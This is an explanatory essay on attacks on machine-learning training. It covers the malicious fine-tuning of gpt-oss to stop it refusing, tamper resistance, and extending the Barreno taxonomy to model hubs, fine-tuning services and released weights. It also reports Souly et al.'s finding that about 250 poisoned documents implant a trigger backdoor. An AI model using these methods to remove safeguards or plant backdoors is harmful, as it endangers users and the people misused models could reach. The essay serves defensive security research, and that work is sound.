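Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt, as they would if the model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material, helped prevent this. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

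It is also unclear how well filtering would work for other kinds of harm. Dangerous biological knowledge appears in a limited set of documents that a filter can find. But writing a convincing fraudulent email takes the same skill as writing an honest one, so no filter could remove that ability from a model without also harming its ordinary writing.

The filter also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half, but that still left the model plenty to learn from. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model built without that cut, to stop refusing requests. The two then did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had little visible effect.

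### Testing the model an attacker could make

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can modify the model as an attacker might and test what it can then do. Safety tests of the original weights can't show this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it rarely refused them. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used a web browser, specialist datasets and exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they used hacking competitions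 in which the model had to break into test systems.

Testing only the original weights can be misleading. On Gryphon Free Response, a biology test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the malicious fine-tuning it did better than the human experts. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures.

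OpenAI tested whether the altered model reached "High" capability under its own safety rules, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, gpt-oss and o3 were about equal, and gpt-oss was about 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 when both could browse the web. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field, and the findings contributed to the decision to release it.

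This is a much harder test than checking how often a model refuses, and the simulated attacker was far better equipped than those of 2023. But its results apply only to the attack methods of 2025. Methods will improve, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if a better attack reveals more dangerous abilities.

The company also asked how much gpt-oss added to what people could already do with other open models. It found that one of those models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models for the comparison, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. This test also becomes easier to pass with every release. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable even as the total risk grows by a large amount.

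Few other developers seem to have tested their models this thoroughly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before the gpt-oss study, found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were running comprehensive tests after removing their models' safeguards. It provides software for such tests.

Researchers also use tampering to compare safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking for their tests because Che and colleagues (2025) had found it the most tamper-resistant of the methods they compared. They left out TAR partly because Che and colleagues had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

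Even a good comparison may not stay valid for long. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that tamper resistance mostly increases the work an attacker has to do, and that this work shrinks once attackers have AI models that can do the engineering. A safeguard that takes a specialist a month to remove today may take an amateur much less time in a few years, even though the published weights have not changed.

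### Whether, when and on what terms to release

The decision to release the weights is the developer's last chance to protect itself against every kind of tampering at once. The developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers, where it can filter requests, block users and replace a faulty version. It can also run the model this way for some months and publish the weights once it knows more about how people misuse the model. Waiting is useful because the developer can't take the weights back after releasing them.

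Governments and other defenders also get some warning from other developers' closed models, though not much time to prepare. O'Brien and colleagues, citing studies from 2024, write that open models tend to trail closed ones by six to twelve months. In 2025, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. If the lag stays the same, open models will reach that level within about a year of closed ones, without the monitoring that a hosted service allows.

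A licence lets the developer forbid certain uses or require users to keep the safeguards. A company with a reputation and assets to lose may comply, but an anonymous criminal can ignore the terms. The developer can also publish filters for users to run alongside the model. These help a business that wants a safe product, but anyone else can switch them off.

Legal liability may give developers a reason to do more to prevent misuse. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that US-style tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a developer might be liable for releasing a model that attackers can easily use to cause serious harm. They do not cite a case in which a court has decided the question.

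Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. The same access that lets an attacker remove safeguards lets honest users adapt a model to their own language or profession and run it without sending private data to a provider. A hospital could fine-tune a model on patient records that never leave its building. Users of open models also keep their work when a company closes a service, while OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will lose theirs.

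Open weights also help researchers. Tamirisa and colleagues published the weights they had protected with TAR, which let Qi, Wei and colleagues show that the protection was weaker than it seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise needed open models to follow emergent misalignment through training. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models make AI more transparent and spread power over it more widely. They released their own models so that other researchers could study how removing part of the training data changes how a model works and behaves.

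## Can the early frameworks be extended to these attackers?

The Berkeley group's game between attacker and defender needs only modest changes to cover outsourced training, model hubs, fine-tuning services and released weights. Its labels for attacks still apply fairly well, but most of its guarantees don't apply in these settings because they depend on the defender running the training. The early model still suits outsiders who poison an honest trainer's data, though recent experiments suggest measuring their power by the number of poisoned documents rather than by their share of the data.

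### A game with five controls

In the original game, training computes f = H(X), and the attacker can influence only X. A fuller version separates the choices that H bundles together:

f = edit(H(X, λ, r))

X is the data and H is the training algorithm. λ now stands for all the hyperparameters, and r for the random numbers, including those that decide the order of the examples. "Edit" means any change someone makes to the parameters after training. In the original game, the defender chooses H and λ, r is drawn at random, and nobody edits the trained parameters.

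Fine-tuning a model takes two rounds of this game, with the second starting from the parameters produced by the first. Barreno and colleagues also considered repeating their game, but their learning procedure H takes only data as input, so it can't start from a model that someone else has already trained.

In this table, "then" separates the original training from later fine-tuning.

| | Own spam filter | Outsourced training | Model hub | Fine-tuning service | Released weights |
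|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Defender, except the attacker's share | Client, but the attacker can alter it | Attacker, then user | Provider, then attacker | Developer, then attacker |
| Algorithm | Defender | Attacker | Attacker, then user | Provider | Developer, then attacker |
| Hyperparameters | Defender | Attacker | Attacker, then user | Provider, then often the attacker | Developer, then attacker |
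| Randomness | Defender | Attacker | Attacker, then user | Provider | Developer, then attacker |
| Final parameters | Defender | Attacker | Attacker, then user | Provider | Developer, then attacker |
| Last to change the model | Defender | Attacker | User | Provider | Attacker |
| Who is harmed | Defender | Client and its customers | User and its customers | Mostly other people | Mostly other people |

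Some services divide control differently. A customer of Tinker, for example, also writes the training loop.

Attacks through hubs and attacks on released weights involve the same two rounds in the opposite order. On a hub, the attacker trains the model first, and the victim can then test, fine-tune or discard it. When a developer releases weights, the attacker trains second and the developer cannot respond. Moving last does not ensure success, though, since a hub user who does not know that a model has a backdoor may fine-tune it and leave the backdoor in place.

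The way the game counts losses needs changing too. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues usually assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, though they say their arguments do not depend on this. With a fine-tuning service or released weights, much of the loss falls on people who are not players in the game, such as fraud victims, so the fuller game has to count their losses separately. A provider that considered only its own losses would probably spend too little on safeguards.

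### Which of the old guarantees survive

Each early guarantee assumes that the defender controls certain parts of training. The next table applies these guarantees to the new settings, supposing that each one covers the type of model used.

| Setting | Limits based on the attacker's share of the data | Number of points needed to move the hypersphere | RONI | Combining experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
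| Own spam filter | Hold | Holds | Works if the quiz mail resembles the attacker's target | Works |
| Outsourced training | Fail, because the trainer can act without the data | Fails, because the trainer can edit the centre | Fails, because the trainer would have to run it | Can work with several independent trainers |
| Model hub | Hold only for the user's own data | Fails, because the uploader can set the centre | Screens only the user's own data | Can work with several independent uploaders |
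| Fine-tuning service | Give no protection when the attacker supplies all the new data | Fails unless the provider keeps old data in the training | Provider can run it, but it may miss a trigger | Fails if the customer wants the harmful answers |
| Released weights | Fail | Fails | Fails, because the developer no longer runs the training | Fails, because the attacker runs the model |

Kearns and Li's theorem and the breakdown point from robust statistics are both limits on the share of bad data a learner can tolerate. Barreno and colleagues note that Kearns and Li's limit is exact for some classes of learner, so an honest trainer using one of them can tolerate any smaller share. But a dishonest trainer can ignore the client's data and return any model they like, even if none of the examples are bad.

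Combining experts extends best to these attackers because its guarantee does not depend on how the experts make their predictions. Suppose a user downloads ten spam filters and nine of them are hostile. If the user applies the weighting rule and learns the correct label of each message afterwards, the combination will in the long run do almost as well as the best filter, no matter which nine are hostile.

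But this guarantee applies to average losses, and a backdoor may need to work only once. If one message in 10,000 carries a trigger and gets through, the average error rises by only 0.01 percentage points. Before the trigger is used, a filter with a backdoor can have as much weight as one without.

### The case that the taxonomy already suffices

Barreno and colleagues wrote in their 2006 paper that a causative attacker has "some measure of control over the training of the learner". A hired trainer clearly has such control. The introduction to the 2010 paper likewise describes causative attacks as ones that alter the training process, without mentioning data. On this reading, the attackers in the four later settings just have more control than the spammers the group studied.

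The other two axes also work for most of the new attacks. The traffic-sign backdoor in the BadNets experiments is a targeted integrity attack because it causes wrong answers only on signs with the sticker. Feeding a network its examples in a harmful order, so that it fails at everything, is an indiscriminate availability attack. Hiding the client's photos in a model's weights is a privacy violation, a category that Huang and colleagues added to the taxonomy in 2011.

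A hostile customer of a fine-tuning service fits even the strict definition of a causative attacker. The customer supplies all the new training data, but the early papers also considered attackers with that much control, for instance in the hypersphere analysis.

When unsure what an attacker can do, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate it, and they call this common practice in computer security. That preference also supports a generous reading.

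### Where the definitions break down

The same 2006 paper also supports the case against extending the frameworks. Its formal definition, like the one from 2010, limits causative attacks to influence over the training data, and the attacker has no move in the game that changes H or f.

An attacker who edits finished weights fits neither the causative nor the exploratory category. The attack is not causative as defined, because it does not involve training data. Even if the definition is loosened to cover any control over training, the attack does not qualify, because training may have finished months earlier. Like an exploratory attack, it leaves training alone, but exploratory attackers study or exploit the filter without changing it.

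The definitions of integrity and availability also depend on a filter's two kinds of error, false negatives and false positives. Barreno and colleagues analyzed only classifiers with two possible answers. They thought extending their treatment of errors to more answers would not be straightforward, and left it to future work.

One can extend these terms to a language model's refusals by treating the model as a filter for requests. Answering a harmful request is then a false negative, and refusing a harmless one is a false positive. This works for the experiments in which fine-tuning removed a model's refusals, but not for emergent misalignment, where the model was right to accept an innocent question and the harm is in what it wrote.

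It is also unclear whose security an attacker violates by altering their own copy of a released model. The altered model does what the attacker wants and is available whenever they want it. The attack goes against the developer's intentions and may harm strangers, but neither the developer nor those strangers are using that copy.

If the taxonomy only has to sort attacks, a small amendment would solve these problems. "Causative" could cover influence over any part of training or over the finished parameters, and "integrity" could cover any harmful behaviour that the attacker chose. But Barreno and colleagues also offered their framework as a way for designers to evaluate a system's security. That use would need a large amendment, because the group's defences and estimates of attackers' effort cover only attackers who act through data. Calling a hired trainer "causative" might lead a client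 to think that a defence such as RONI applies.

### How later frameworks widened the attacker's powers

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) looks at the whole system around a model instead of the learning algorithm alone. It lists four kinds of people who may be involved: data owners, system builders, users, and outsiders. For a face recognition login, these might be the company that installs it, the software vendor, the company's staff, and anyone else who can get in front of the camera. An analyst decides how far to trust each group, and may trust it to do some things but not others. The trusted-learner assumption then becomes one choice among several, and the analyst has to state it.

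They also rank what an attacker can do to training, from weakest to strongest.

| Capability | What the attacker does | Example from the attacks described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Sees some or all of the training data | Training a private copy of a filter to test messages on |
| Injection | Adds examples to the training data | The dictionary attack on SpamBayes |
| Modification | Changes existing examples | An insider who alters legitimate mail |
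| Logic corruption | Tampers with the learning algorithm | Malicious code in the loss calculation |

Logic corruption describes much of what a hired trainer can do, although Papernot and colleagues do not use hired trainers as examples. They say it is sometimes easy, because an attacker can collude with an untrusted part of the training system, and very hard to defend against.

After naming this power, they say little more about it, and their survey of attacks on training covers only data poisoning. They explain that an attacker without limits can obviously make a learner compute anything, so only attacks that work within limits are worth studying. Nelson sets unlimited adversaries aside for a similar reason. This reasoning is less convincing for a hired trainer, who has to pass the client's accuracy test and may also have to evade a search for backdoors.

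The ranking also leaves out edits to a finished model. For attacks after training, Papernot and colleagues consider attackers who know a model's parameters and use them to find inputs it gets wrong, but who do not change the model.

Their definitions of the attacker's goals are broader than the Berkeley group's. An integrity attack makes a system produce outputs the attacker chose, and an availability attack reduces a system's quality, speed or accessibility, so neither definition depends on a filter's false positives and false negatives. They add confidentiality, which covers theft of the model itself. However, they exclude AI's effects on the safety of society, so they say little about an owner who uses a model against other people.

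*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of ten years of research, mentions attackers who manipulate "the training data or the trained model". It describes how an attacker can publish a pre-trained network containing a backdoor, hoping that companies will fine-tune the network for their own products. This is the model hub attack, which the review illustrates with the stop sign from the BadNets experiments.

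Their formal model does not include it. They still define a causative attacker as one who can manipulate training and test data, and an exploratory attacker as one who can manipulate only test data. They write the best attack as

D* = the D′ in Φ(D) that maximizes A(D′, θ)

D is the attacker's initial set of examples, and Φ(D) contains every version of it that the attacker could produce. A measures how well the attack achieves its goal, and θ is what the attacker knows, which may include the trained parameters. The attacker chooses only D′, a set of examples. To cover a poisoned upload, the framework would also have to include the attacker's choice of a set of weights.

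Biggio and Roli add one distinction that helps with backdoors. They separate which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong from which wrong answer the attacker wants, and call the second "error specificity". For example, an attacker might want the model to classify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, or might accept any mistake. Other researchers had used "targeted" for a particular wrong answer and "indiscriminate" for any wrong answer, but in the Berkeley taxonomy these words refer to the choice of inputs. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check which meaning applies.

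A later survey, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), divides attacks by who does the training. The victim may train a model from scratch, fine-tune a downloaded model, or outsource the training. In the first two cases the attacker tampers with the data. When training is outsourced, the victim loses control of it, and a dishonest trainer or someone who intercepts the model can tamper with the training procedure. The survey treats federated learning, in which many participants help train a shared model, as a special case of outsourcing that requires trust in every participant. In all these cases the victim is the person who wants the model, so none of them covers a hostile customer of a fine-tuning service or a hostile user of released weights.

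The 2025 taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards agency, lists model control as a capability in its own right.

### What the old model still describes well

A company that trains a language model on text from the public web is in much the same position as an organization that trains its own spam filter. The company chooses the algorithm and settings and holds the weights, but strangers write much of the data. The early model describes an attack by one of those strangers well, but it is less reliable for estimating how much text the attacker needs.

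Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or twice that many. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

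The measure of success was the increase in perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, when the trigger was added to a prompt. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The next table shows what share of the training data 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, make up at each model size. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would have needed if the poisoned share had to match the smallest model's. The middle two percentages and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

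| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model here would be about 155,000 documents of this length. Collecting more clean data makes the attack harder if the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, but offers little protection if a fixed number of documents is enough. Collecting from more of the web also gives the attacker more places to plant those documents.

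The arithmetic of SpamBayes suggests why a count can matter more than a share. With the invented counts from the earlier dictionary attack example, 101 attack messages raised the raw score of "agenda" from 0.20 to 0.73. If the training set were 100 times as large and the word equally common in it, the same 101 messages would raise the score only to 0.22, because the honest mail would outweigh them.

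By contrast, a nonsense word that no honest message contains has a raw score of 1 as soon as it appears in any spam. With s = 1 and x = 0.5, ten attack messages give it a final score of 0.95, whether the filter has trained on a thousand other messages or a million. A backdoor's trigger is similar because clean data rarely contain it and so provide little evidence against what the attacker wants the model to learn.

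This comparison is limited because a language model does not keep separate counts for each word. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model of 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor gradually weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. In SpamBayes, by contrast, more clean mail without the nonsense word would not lower that word's score.

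The results are also consistent with Kearns and Li. Their theorem concerns a learner's error rate on the kind of examples it will normally receive, and 250 documents are far too few to raise that rate much. The attacker instead wants a particular response to an input that normally never occurs, so a backdoor looks harmless when measured by its effect on average accuracy.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and mixed the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless ones. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the trigger worked, while the amount of harmless data made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service gave similar results. A dishonest contractor hired to write training data might supply such examples.

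Packing more poisoned examples into each batch somewhat increased the total number needed to implant the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times. Unlike an outsider who posts text on the web, a hired trainer can choose the batches, so the two might need different amounts of poison for the same backdoor.

An attacker may not be able to use these results against a finished chatbot. The backdoors from the original training had simple effects, and in the researchers' tests, the later training that turns a model into an assistant removed them. But those tests used fairly small models, and earlier studies of whether backdoors survive had mixed results. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the number may not stay constant for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

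The defender in these experiments still has all the powers that the early frameworks assumed, including screening the data. If a filter caught 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker would have to plant about 25,000 to get 250 through. RONI would be a poor filter here, because the defender would have to retrain a language model to check each document, and the examples it tests the model on would be unlikely to contain the trigger.
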